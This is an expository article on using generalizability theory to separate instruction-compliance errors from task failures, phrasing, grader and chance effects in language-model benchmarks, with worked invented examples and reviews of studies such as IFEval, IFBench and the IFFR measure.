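# Separating instruction compliance error from task difficulty in language model evaluations

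## Instruction-following scores and generalizability theory

Instruction-following evaluation tests whether a language model meets explicit requirements in a prompt, such as keeping to a word limit, answering in a given format or leaving out a certain word. These requirements are called constraints, and the underlying problem or request is called the task content. Evaluators give a model a few hundred prompts that combine the two, score the responses and publish the percentage that passed. Generalizability theory is a statistical method from educational measurement that splits the variation in a set of scores by source. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models, which raises the question of whether it can separate the reasons models fail.

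A model's response to the prompt "Explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words" can be marked as a fail for several reasons. The explanation may be wrong, for example by saying that plants take in oxygen to make sugar, which is a task failure. Or it may be right but 140 words long, which is a compliance error because the response violates a constraint in the prompt. Perhaps the model would have kept to the limit if the user had written "Do not go over 100 words" at the end. Different wordings that ask for the same task under the same constraints are called phrasings, and models can react differently to them. The grader, which may be a program, a second language model or a person, can also make a mistake. A program might count every symbol in a chemical equation as a word, for example. Finally, the fail may be due to chance, because language models usually choose each next word partly at random,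 so one prompt can yield 96 words on one run and 104 on the next.

A pass rate scores all of these failures as zero. Zhou and Shbita (2026) observe in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that a low benchmark score often leaves the cause of failure unclear, so developers try to raise scores without knowing what to fix.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 48 prompts with a length constraint. They varied the number of words from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, under each of "at least", "at most" and "around", for a total of 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, even though the topic was no harder and any response that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. The change must come from some mixture of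 chance and the model's reaction to a particular number, but we cannot tell from the pass rates alone how much each contributes.

### IFEval and its scoring

IFEval was the first benchmark built to measure instruction following, according to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a successor. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) designed IFEval using only constraints that a short program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive and judge models make errors of their own. The constraints fall into 25 types in nine groups. Some concern length (at most N words, exactly N paragraphs), and others concern keywords, letter case, punctuation or format, such as a title in double angular brackets or an entire response in JSON.

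The benchmark has 541 prompts. To make them, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base prompt such as "write an essay", then used a language model to remove impossible combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. They had a model reword the remaining prompts, and checked and edited every prompt by hand. They reworded the prompts because a single stock wording would make it hard to tell whether a model was good at following a constraint or only at following one phrasing of it. But each finished prompt has only one wording, so nobody can measure the effect of phrasing, which is spread across the benchmark.

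IFEval yields four scores because it measures accuracy at two levels and has a strict and a loose version of each. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of individual constraints met. A response that meets two of three constraints therefore adds two successes to the instruction-level score and none to the prompt-level score. Strict scoring runs the checking program on the unaltered response, which produces some false failures. For example, a model told to end an email with a certain postscript may put it in bold, and the formatting marks break the match. Loose scoring also checks the response with its formatting marks, first line and last line removed in every combination. This gives eight versions including the original, and a constraint counts as met if any of them passes.

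The loose rule can pass responses that break the instruction, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the photosynthesis response runs to 104 words and opens with the line "Sure, here is a short explanation:". Strict scoring fails it. Loose scoring removes the six-word opening, counts 98 words and passes it, although the user received 104. In the original tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had a prompt-level accuracy of 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. For PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%. Loose scoring therefore raised GPT-4's accuracy by 2.4 points and PaLM 2 S's by 3.9 on the same responses.

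The programs check constraints and almost never content. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words, and the program checks only the length, so a response with the wrong name could pass. Zhou and Shbita tested an extreme case, a mock model that outputs "AAA" whatever the prompt. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, not far below the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, mostly by satisfying formatting constraints. A high IFEval score is therefore evidence about compliance with checkable constraints, but very little evidence about anything else in the response.

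By 2025 the leading models scored close to the maximum on IFEval. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, then built a harder extension, IFEval++, from close variants of each prompt. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, mention scores above 80% from models with as few as two billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they wrote 58 new types and attached them to requests from real users. On the resulting benchmark, IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50%.

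Pyatkin and colleagues read the gap as overfitting, in which skill at familiar constraints does not carry over to new ones. They also show that training on a wider variety of constraints raises scores on unseen ones, which is consistent with this. But they chose the new constraints partly for being challenging. One requires a two-to-one ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences, which would be hard even for a model that had never seen IFEval. The drop therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, in unknown proportions. Later benchmarks have increased the number of constraints; the one in *LIFT* puts up to 80 in a prompt.

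IFBench shows that a score on one collection of constraints can be a poor guide to the score on another. Users are not interested in IFEval's 541 prompts in particular. The evaluator therefore wants to generalize from those prompts to all the others that could have been used instead, and generalizability theory deals with that step.

### From one error term to several

Generalizability theory comes from examinations. A pupil writes one essay, one teacher marks it, and the school wants to know how well the pupil writes in general. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats the mark as a true score plus a random error: X = T + E. The error term combines the effects of the topic, the teacher's severity and the pupil's headache that morning, and the equation provides no way to separate them.

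Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, redefined reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to the universe of observations it came from. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) extended the idea to several sources of error in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam (1972) gave the full treatment in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan and Liao (2020) write in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from that book, though they themselves think its origins could be traced to the 1920s. Recent papers on language models mostly take the theory from Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

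In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as pupils in a school or, usually, the models under test here. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item, the phrasing, the grader or the run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that puts models in the place of pupils, lists four main sources of instability in AI evaluation: prompt format, random sampling of the output, disagreement among judges, and the selection of benchmark items. It matters which source is largest, because adding items does not reduce disagreement among judges.

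The evaluator decides which conditions are acceptable substitutes for one another. If any school-level science question could have replaced the one about photosynthesis, all such questions belong to the universe. The universe score, which is never observed, is in the words of the 1972 book "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". Two evaluators may define the universe differently, so one model can have two legitimate universe scores. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of essay raters. One investigator may accept only college instructors with doctorates in English, while another wants high school teachers, so the first investigator's results may be of little use to the second.

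Two facets are crossed when every level of one appears with every level of the other, as when all graders score all items. One facet is nested in another when each of its levels appears with only one level of the other. If the 100-word limit appears only in the photosynthesis task and the ban on commas only in the short story task, constraints are nested in tasks. A low score on the story task could then be due to the ban or to the difficulty of writing the story, and no calculation from these scores can separate the two effects.

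A facet is random when the evaluator treats its levels as a sample and wants to generalize beyond them, and fixed when the same levels would return in every repetition. Brennan illustrates the effect of this choice with an invented writing test that has three essay prompts and two raters. With both facets random, the generalizability coefficient (defined below; 1 is perfect) is 0.74. A second investigator fixes the prompts and gets 0.88 from the same data, but this higher coefficient applies only to those three prompts. Fixing every facet would leave no error by definition, so Brennan calls that case nonsensical.

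Evaluators can fix a facet without noticing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters of language learners' writing, gives the example of a researcher who runs one judge model many times with one prompt and finds that the ratings agree. The agreement holds for that judge and prompt, but repeated runs cannot reveal a quirk of the pair because it recurs in every run.

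The analysis has two stages. A generalizability (G) study collects data under varied conditions and estimates the variance components, the parts of score variance due to each facet or combination of facets. A decision (D) study uses those estimates to predict how precise a planned evaluation would be. In a school, adding raters means paying more salaries. For language models, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that every facet uses the same resource, model calls, so a D study can trade items against phrasings and repeated runs within one computing budget.

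### A small table of models and items

The simplest case has one facet. Three invented models each answer four items, ten times per item, and each cell of the table holds the number of responses out of ten that met the constraint. (Single pass/fail marks fit the arithmetic less comfortably than counts do.)

| | Ice rink history, with a title | Packing list, exactly 5 bullets | Photosynthesis, at most 100 words | Short story, no commas | Mean |
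|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Model B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Model C | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Differences between models and between items don't fully explain the scores, because B beats A on photosynthesis although A is better overall. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, write each score in such a table as the sum of the grand mean, the effect of the object of measurement (p, for person; here a model), the effect of the item (i), and a residual (pi,e). The residual combines the interaction, which is the tendency of particular models to do well or badly on particular items, with every other influence on the score. One observation per cell is not enough to separate the two.

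An analysis of variance turns the table into three estimates. The mean squares are 16 for models, 10 for items and 2 for the residual, and from these follow

σ²(pi,e) = 2

σ²(p) = (16 − 2) / 4 = 3.5

σ²(i) = (10 − 2) / 3 = 2.67

where the divisors are the number of items and the number of models. The first quantity is the residual variance, the second the variance of the models' universe scores, and the third the variance in item difficulty.

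How much error a score contains depends on its use. If the evaluator only wants to rank the models, item difficulty does no harm, since all of them faced the same items and an easy set lifts everyone equally. Only the residual can upset the order. For an average over n′ items, relative error is therefore

σ²(δ) = σ²(pi,e) / n′

If the claim is that model A meets its constraints eight times out of ten, the luck of the item draw matters too, because a harder set would have given a lower figure. Absolute error includes it:

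σ²(Δ) = σ²(i) / n′ + σ²(pi,e) / n′

Each kind of error has its coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings and the dependability coefficient for absolute levels:

Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)]

With the four items in the table, relative error is 0.5 and absolute error is 1.17, so Eρ² is 0.88 and Φ is 0.75. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the absolute scores. A D study can estimate both coefficients for other test lengths by changing n′. A single item would give an Eρ² of 0.64 and a Φ of 0.43, and twenty items would give 0.97 and 0.94.

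These figures are less certain than they look, because estimated variance components are unstable in small samples. Shavelson and Webb call this instability the Achilles heel of the theory. Their formula, applied to the observed mean squares, gives the model component a standard error of about 4.0, which is larger than the component itself (3.5). Three models are far too few for a precise estimate, and real evaluations are often not much more precise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to safety scores from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that wraps around a model and manages its prompts and steps). It treated both benchmarks and scaffolds as random because the question was whether a model would keep its position if either changed. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is compatible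 with either a worthless ranking or a good one.

A low coefficient also has two possible causes, large errors or small differences between models, because the variance between models is in both the numerator and the denominator. If the three models had been nearly equal, with σ²(p) at 0.1 and the same errors, Eρ² would have fallen from 0.88 to 0.17 even though the scores were just as precise. This happens when a benchmark is near its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart, with scores near the highest observed level, and reports high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. On such a benchmark, the generalizability coefficient may be low even when every model follows instructions very well.

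### Variance components and the single response

Variance components cannot explain an individual failure, such as one of model A's four failures on photosynthesis. Brennan defines a component over a population of objects and a universe of conditions, so the item component of 2.67 describes how widely average scores spread from item to item. It cannot be divided among the cells of the table or the responses within a cell. Items account for a third of the total variance, but it does not follow that a third of any one failure is due to the item.

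The variance components also depend on which other models are included in the analysis. Removing model C from the table and repeating the analysis raises the residual's share of the total variance from 24% to 57% and lowers the items' share from 33% to 19%, even though model A's responses are unchanged.

Model A's score of 6 on the photosynthesis item is the grand mean of 6, plus 2 because A scores better than average, minus 1 because the item is harder than average, minus 1 left over. Here "harder than average" means only that the item's mean score across models is 1 point below the grand mean. The item combines one task, one limit and one wording, and we can't tell from the scores which of the three made it hard. The leftover point could reflect a real weakness of model A on this item, bad luck in ten runs, or a checking program that miscounts because of how A formats its answers.

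Some errors do not appear in any variance component. Stanford AIMS Lab compares them to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. If the checking program wrongly failed one in ten passing responses from every model on every item, all the scores would drop by about the same proportion, and most of the error would appear only as a lower grand mean.

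To explain the one failure, an evaluator has to go back to the item and change one thing at a time. Ten more runs of the same prompt would show whether the model usually keeps to the limit. A person can recount the words. The evaluator can also ask for the same explanation with no limit, to see whether the model knows how photosynthesis works, or move the limit to the end of the prompt. Variance components from a suitable G study help the evaluator decide which of these to try first, because they show which conditions tend to matter across many models and items. Even so, a recount may be enough to explain this particular response.

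## Compliance errors and task failures

To tell compliance errors from task failures, an evaluator has to score each response twice, once for its content and once for its constraints. Suppose a model answers 100 science questions, each with a word limit, and the (invented) counts are these:

| | Within the limit | Over the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content correct | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Content wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
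| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 85%, compliance is 80%, and the score that requires both is 70%. Among correct answers, compliance is 82% (70 of 85). A developer who sees only the 70% score knows that 30 responses failed, but not that 15 only needed shortening or that ten kept to the limit but got the science wrong.

Accuracy and compliance rates are not enough to fill in the table, because they don't show how often the two kinds of error fall on the same response. With rates of 85% and 80%, anywhere from 65% to 80% of responses could pass on both counts. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on 420 mathematics problems with constraints attached. It counted a final answer as correct whether or not the response met the constraints. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B met every constraint in 50.7%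 of its responses and reached the right answer in 64.3%, so it could have done both in as few as 15% of responses or as many as 51%. The choice of score can also change the ranking. The larger Qwen3-32B was correct more often (70.0%) but compliant less often (43.8%).

The gap can be much wider than in the invented table. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored correctness and compliance separately on 334 university-level science problems, with constraints such as stating one's assumptions or checking the units. Strong models were correct more than 80% of the time, but on problems with several constraints, no model met all of them more than 29.6% of the time. If both figures held for one model on the same problems, at least half of its responses would be correct but non-compliant. However, a response passed only if it explicitly stated the required evidence, so a solution with the right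 units throughout still failed if it didn't state a unit check. Su and colleagues attribute many of the failures to such omissions rather than to bad science.

Whether a wrong answer is worse than a non-compliant one depends on the user. A program that reads the output may crash on a correct answer in the wrong format, while a student who asked for 100 words would rather have a correct answer of 140 words than a wrong one of the requested length. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for the reward models that score responses during training, uses test items that compare several responses. It found no way to settle in advance whether a poor response that satisfies a constraint is better than a good one that misses it, so it takes all the responses to a prompt from one model, which keeps their quality roughly equal.

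Later analysis cannot separate compliance errors from task failures in a combined score. Variance components computed from the 70% would mix the difficulty of the science with the difficulty of the word limits, so evaluators have to separate the two when they score the responses.

### Hard cases

Some constraints are tasks in themselves. "Explain photosynthesis in exactly 300 letters" requires counting letters, which is difficult for language models because they process text in chunks that are often several letters long. A model that aims for 300 letters and writes 312 has made a compliance error, and so has one that ignores the limit and writes 900, because the definition depends on the response and not its cause. To investigate the cause, an evaluator can test counting as a separate task by asking the model how many letters a finished paragraph contains. If the model can't count them, writing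 312 letters is weak evidence that it disregards instructions. *RewardBench 2* removed the most extreme constraints of this kind, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because response quality suffered.

An instruction can also change what the right answer is. For example, an arithmetic problem whose answer is 12 might come with the added instruction "return twice the answer". A reply of 12 is correct but non-compliant if doubling is a constraint on how to report the result, but wrong if doubling is part of the task, because the right answer is then 24. A reply of 26 is harder to classify. The model may have worked out 13 and doubled it, which would be compliant but incorrect, or it may have worked out 12 and made a mistake in doubling it. The evaluator can use the two-by-two table here only if they can recover the undoubled answer from the reply.

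A correct answer in the wrong format is easier to classify, but automatic scoring often misclassifies it. Suppose option C is Paris and the prompt says to reply with the letter only. The reply "Paris" is correct but breaks the format instruction. A program that accepts only an exact match to "C" records this compliance error as a task failure, so the score understates the model's knowledge of geography.

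Two graders can reasonably disagree about whether a 140-word response satisfies a vague constraint such as "keep it brief". Su and colleagues used the language models GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash as judges. The judges gave scores of 68.7% and 88.0% under loosely specified criteria, and 79.1% and 81.4% after the researchers added the scoring points and thresholds to the judges' prompt. Most of the 19-point gap therefore came from the criteria. But a precise rubric is fair only if the tested model has the same information. If the rubric sets a limit of 100 words and the prompt says only "brief", a 140-word response fails because of a limit the model was never given.

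Constraints can also contradict each other. If a prompt asks for at least 200 words and at most ten, every model will make a compliance error, and the fault is in the prompt. Fu and colleagues filtered out incompatible combinations by hand, but such a check can miss milder conflicts. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested five models on prompts with up to 20 constraints and found that some constraints make others harder to satisfy, while other combinations make compliance easier. A constraint can also conflict with the requested content. Naming all fifty US states takes more than twenty words, so a complete answer must break a twenty-word limit.

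### Same question, different instruction

The 82% in the invented table is the compliance rate among correct responses. This rate depends on which questions the model answered correctly under the constraint, and the constraint may have affected the content of its answers. A stronger design is to ask the model the same question twice, with different instructions, and use one response to establish that the model can do the task.

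Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, paired a standard instruction with a non-standard one on three tasks:

- In multiple-choice questions, the non-standard instruction was to choose an incorrect option.
- In sentiment classification, where the model labels a text as positive or negative, it was to give the opposite of the true label.
- In arithmetic word problems, it was to return twice the answer.

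The study used three datasets per task and three wordings of each instruction, and averaged the results over the wordings. It tested five versions of Qwen3.5, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model always gave its most probable output, so random sampling did not affect the results.

Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR):

IFFR = P(ŷₙₛ = y | ŷₛ = y)

Here y is the correct answer to the original question, ŷₛ is the model's answer under the standard instruction, and ŷₙₛ is its answer under the non-standard one. IFFR is the share of items solved under the standard instruction on which the model repeats its answer under the non-standard one, even though that instruction calls for a different answer. If a model solves 80 of 100 questions under the standard instruction and repeats its answer on 60 of those 80 under the non-standard one, its IFFR is 75%.

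Without the condition, the measure would be the share of all items on which the model gives the original answer despite the non-standard instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina also report this share, as "non-standard accuracy", but it can mislead. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the 2B model (two billion parameters) returned the original answer only 3.7% of the time when told to double it, against 17.2% for the 27B model. The 2B model looks better at following the instruction because it could solve only 5.9% of the problems, so it rarely had a correct answer to repeat. Among the problems each model had solved, the failure rate was 21.5% for the 2B model and 17.7% for the 27B model.

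In sentiment classification, by contrast, non-standard accuracy overstates failures to follow the instruction. If a model misreads a positive review as negative and then, as instructed, gives the opposite of its own judgment, it outputs "positive". This matches the true label, so non-standard accuracy counts it as a failure. On the largest sentiment dataset, the 27B model had a non-standard accuracy of 10.0% and an IFFR of 2.7%, so about three quarters of its apparent failures were on texts it had misjudged under the standard instruction.

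Conditioning on solved items removes both distortions. It also removes much of the task difficulty, because the model has already answered the same question correctly. The difficulty of the change itself remains. Doubling the answer is an extra step, and the arithmetic prompts told the models not to explain, so they had to solve the problem and double the answer without written working.

The table below gives the results for one dataset from each task. "Solved" is accuracy under the standard instruction, and all figures are percentages.

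| Model size | RACE-Middle (reading questions): solved | IFFR | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews): solved | IFFR | MultiArith: solved | IFFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

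On RACE-Middle, the smallest model solved 70% of the questions, but on almost all of those it chose the correct option again when told to choose an incorrect one, a failure that an accuracy score would not have shown. The largest model failed this way on only 4.2% of the questions it solved. Larger models generally failed less often, but on MultiArith the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9B to 17.7% at 27B.

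A low IFFR should be compared with chance. A model that picked one of four options at random under the non-standard instruction would have an IFFR of 25%, the same as the 9B model's on RACE-Middle. That rate alone therefore can't show that the 9B model was following the instruction, whereas 4.2% is far too low for random choice. The measure is more lenient on arithmetic, because any number except the original answer is not counted as a failure. The 2B model had an IFFR of 21.5% on MultiArith, but it may have returned wrong numbers instead of doubling the answer in some of the other 78.5% of cases.

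### What conditioning leaves behind

Each model's IFFR covers only the questions that model solved, so two models' rates come from different sets of questions. On RACE-Middle, this difference cannot explain the gap between the 27B and 0.8B models. The 27B model solved about 1,364 of the 1,436 questions and failed to follow the non-standard instruction on about 57 of those. Both models must have solved at least 935 of the same questions. Even if all 57 failures were among these, the 27B model's rate on them would be about 6%, far below the 0.8B model's 95.7%.

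The reversal on MultiArith is less certain. Farajidizaji and Raina interpret it as the largest model sometimes going back to the familiar arithmetic task. The 27B model repeated the original answer on about 31 of the problems it had solved. But the 9B model had left about 39 problems unsolved, so its rate excluded them. If the 31 failures were all among those 39, the larger model would have followed the instruction on every problem that both models solved. The rate also depended on the wording, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across the three versions. Computing both rates on the shared problems would settle whether the reversal is real. But restricting a comparison to items that every model solves generally leaves mostly easy items, and when one model solves only 16 of 180, few are left to compare.

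A single correct answer is also weak evidence that the model can do the task. If the 0.8B model guessed evenly among the four options whenever it did not know the answer, its 70.2% on RACE-Middle would mean that it knew the answer to about 60% of the questions and guessed another 10% correctly. About one in seven of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. The problem is worse with two sentiment labels, because guessing succeeds half the time.

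A wrong answer under the standard instruction does not prove that a model can't solve the problem, either. On MultiArith, the 0.8B model gave the original answer to 14.8% of the problems when told to double it, but to only 8.7% when told to give it unchanged. The model could evidently produce some answers that it missed under the standard instruction, and conditioning excluded those problems. Rerunning the prompt would not help, since these models always give the same output for the same prompt. Requiring a correct answer under all three standard wordings would be a firmer test of ability, but would leave fewer items.

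### Option labels

For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina compared the scores each model gave to the permitted next words, such as A, B, C and D, and took the highest-scoring word as its choice. Because the models did not write their own answers, they could not reply "Paris", write a numeral in place of a letter or decline to give a wrong answer. This makes the two instructions easy to compare, but it removes format errors by design.

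Such errors were common when Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, let models write freely. They used two large multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU with four options per question and MMLU-Pro with up to ten. They labelled the options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, without changing the options' content. They counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the label of the right option.

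In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to respond with only the label. Averaged over 20 models, accuracy on MMLU was 63.1% with numbers as labels, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. The questions were identical, so the models' knowledge of the subjects cannot explain the difference. In a second experiment, Lim and Lim removed the instruction and kept everything else. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 10.8 points with Roman numerals and by 1.9 with numbers, while the 5.7-point fall with letters was not statistically significant. Without the instruction, a reply such as "B. Kidney" breaks no rule but exact matching still marks it wrong, so these falls do not measure compliance.

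A third experiment kept the instruction and the labels but left the options blank. A model that always replied with a valid label would score about 25% on MMLU by chance. Average accuracy was 23.3% with numbers, 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Lim and Lim conclude that models cannot carry out even a simple instruction in isolation. Scores as low as the last two suggest many invalid replies, but a question with blank options has no correct option, and a reply that pointed this out would score zero. Lim and Lim also added three worked examples to show the required format. On MMLU-Pro this changed average accuracy by 3.1 points for letters, −0.2 for numbers and 3.3 for Roman numerals, but none of these changes was significant.

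Lim and Lim also measured label fidelity, the share of replies that are valid labels, whether or not they are correct. On MMLU-Pro it was 98.8% with numbers, 51.2% with letters and 44.1% with Roman numerals. Many models wrote a number when the prompt required something else. When the researchers accepted numbers as well, 13 models had more than 80% acceptable replies, up from 7.

Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39.4% on MMLU-Pro with number labels and 8.4% with letter labels. The second score is below random guessing, but most of the lost accuracy was due to format, because the model gave a valid label 99.8% of the time with numbers and only 15.0% of the time with letters. Dividing accuracy by label fidelity, the rate of valid labels, does not recover the model's knowledge. The result with letters would be 56%, much higher than the 39% with numbers, presumably because the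 model tended to give valid letters on questions that were also easier for it. Conditioning on compliance affects which items are counted, just as conditioning on correctness does.

Lim and Lim tested only open models and ran them in compressed form to save memory. The exact rates may not carry over to uncompressed or proprietary models, but the scoring problem does.

### Answers of the right type

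Label fidelity gives credit for a compliant answer even when it is wrong. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, extend this idea to answers that have no fixed list of labels. They study how models represent instructions internally, so they needed to know whether a model was responding to the instruction at all. They paired each input with two different instructions. Given an adjective, the model had to produce either the comparative or the antonym. Given an animal, it had to either name the animal's typical colour or state whether it can fly.

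Instructional accuracy is the share of answers that are of the requested type, whether or not they are correct. For the colour task, a judge model decides only whether the answer is the name of a colour. If the animal is a flamingo, "blue" passes and "yes" does not. Most of the OLMo-2 models tested, which are small open models, scored above 50% on most tasks.

Instructional accuracy can distinguish a model that does not know what colour flamingos are from one that is answering a different question, but it is easy to satisfy. A model that answered "red" for every animal would get 100% instructional accuracy on the colour task. For antonyms, the judge accepts any English adjective in its standard form, so a model that repeated the input word would pass without having followed the instruction. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

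### Instructions that depend on the answer

In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to identify both compliance errors and task failures from a single response. They took questions from five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and added instructions that apply to the answer, such as "print the correct answer in reverse", "increase it by one if it is a number" or "sort the incorrect options". A program can compute the required output in advance, so the evaluation doesn't need a judge model. The baseline is accuracy when the model only has to print the label of the correct option.

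Every model did much worse with the added instructions. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, had a baseline score of 0.81. Its score fell by 0.04 when it had to print the text of the answer instead of the label, and by 0.32 when it had to change the text, for example by reversing it or alternating upper and lower case. Its score fell by an average of 36% across the instruction categories, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started at 0.36, fell by an average of 90%. Some of this decline is not a failure to follow instructions in the ordinary sense, because reversing a string is a skill, like counting letters, and a model may attempt it and make a mistake.

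To find the source of the errors, Murthy and colleagues listed the outputs that each kind of failure would produce. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", a wrong option is "Rome", and the instruction is to reverse the correct answer. The output "Paris" is an instruction-following error, because the model found the answer but did not reverse it. The output "emoR" is a knowledge error, because the model reversed the wrong option. The output "Rome" is on both lists, because the model chose the wrong option and did not reverse it. Each of these outputs corresponds to one of the three failing cells in the two-by-two table.

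The method could classify about 80% of the errors. The rest matched nothing on the lists, and they were common among the weakest models. With the text-changing instructions, nearly 48% of all Llama-3.2-1B outputs were unclassifiable errors. Murthy and colleagues regard these as probably more severe instruction-following failures. That is plausible for some of them, but others could equally come from a model that attempted the reversal and garbled it.

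The distractor instructions avoid testing skill when they don't apply to the answer. For example, "Increase the answer by one if it is a number" requires no change when the answer is "Paris", so a model that can give the correct answer should do just as well with the instruction as without it. Yet scores fell by 5–10% for Llama models, 20–30% for Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi models, and 10–15% for the strongest models in the study. Distractors about reversing text or changing its case led to larger falls of 55–75% for most models. Some of these distractors partly applied, since a number with several digits can be reversed, so the larger falls include some failures of skill.

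## Which study designs can separate the sources of variance

Scoring content and constraints separately gives each response a compliance score that a wrong answer cannot lower. These scores still vary with the task, the constraint, the phrasing, the grader and chance. Researchers can separate these effects only if the study includes the necessary combinations of conditions, because later analysis cannot make up for missing ones.

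### The model for one compliance mark

Let m stand for the model under test, t for the task, c for the constraint, f for the phrasing (the form of words), g for the grader and r for the run. The mark that one grader gives one response is then

X = μ + m + t + c + f + g

  + mt + mc + mf + mg

  + tc + tf + tg + cf + cg + fg

  + interactions of three or more + r + e

Here μ is the grand mean, r is the chance variation in a single response, and e is the remaining variation, such as when a judge model marks the same response differently on a second reading. The other single letters are main effects, and pairs of letters are interactions. Each term except μ has a variance component.

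| Term | A large component means that | It affects |
|---|---|---|
| Model (m) | some models comply more than others on average | the differences the evaluator wants to measure |
| Task (t) | all models comply less on some tasks | levels only |
| Constraint (c) | all models find some constraints hard | levels only |
| Phrasing (f) | some wordings lower compliance for all models | levels only |
| Grader (g) | some graders are stricter with every model | levels only |
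| Model × task (mt) | particular models comply less on particular tasks | rankings and levels |
| Model × constraint (mc) | a constraint is hard for some models and easy for others | rankings and levels |
| Model × phrasing (mf) | a wording suits some models better than others | rankings and levels |
| Model × grader (mg) | a grader favours some models over others | rankings and levels |

Any term that contains m can change the order of the models. So can r and e, because chance and grading noise differ from one response to the next. The other terms, including interactions such as task × constraint, raise or lower all the models' scores together, but only if every model gets the same prompts and graders. When two companies' published scores come from differently worded prompts, the phrasing effect also adds error to the ranking.

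Purpura and colleagues found a clear interaction between model and constraint. Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time when told to arrange the body of a text as a list with dashes, while Qwen3 8B complied only 34% of the time. When told to keep the body to two or three paragraphs, Qwen3 complied 99% of the time and Llama 81%. If a benchmark included only one of these constraints, the choice of constraint would determine which model ranked higher.

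The full model has many variance components. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, crossed four factors (pupils, tasks and two parts of the scoring software) and had to estimate 15 components from 14,400 scores. Crossing five factors gives 31 components, before counting any repeated runs. Few evaluators need to estimate every component separately, but evaluators need to know which ones their design has merged.

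### When every prompt has its own task and constraint

Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts, and each combines a new task with a new constraint. An analysis of variance can estimate how much the prompts differ in difficulty, and the answer might be an item component of 0.060. (On a scale where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, that is a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points between prompts.) The item component is the sum of three others:

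σ²(item) = σ²(t) + σ²(c) + σ²(tc)

The data determine only the total. All of these splits fit equally well:

| Task | Constraint | Task × constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.060 |

Adding 5,000 more prompts of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.060 more precise but would not show how much of it comes from each source. The terms containing m merge in the same way, so a model × item component could reflect differences in how models perform on particular tasks, particular constraints or particular pairs of the two.

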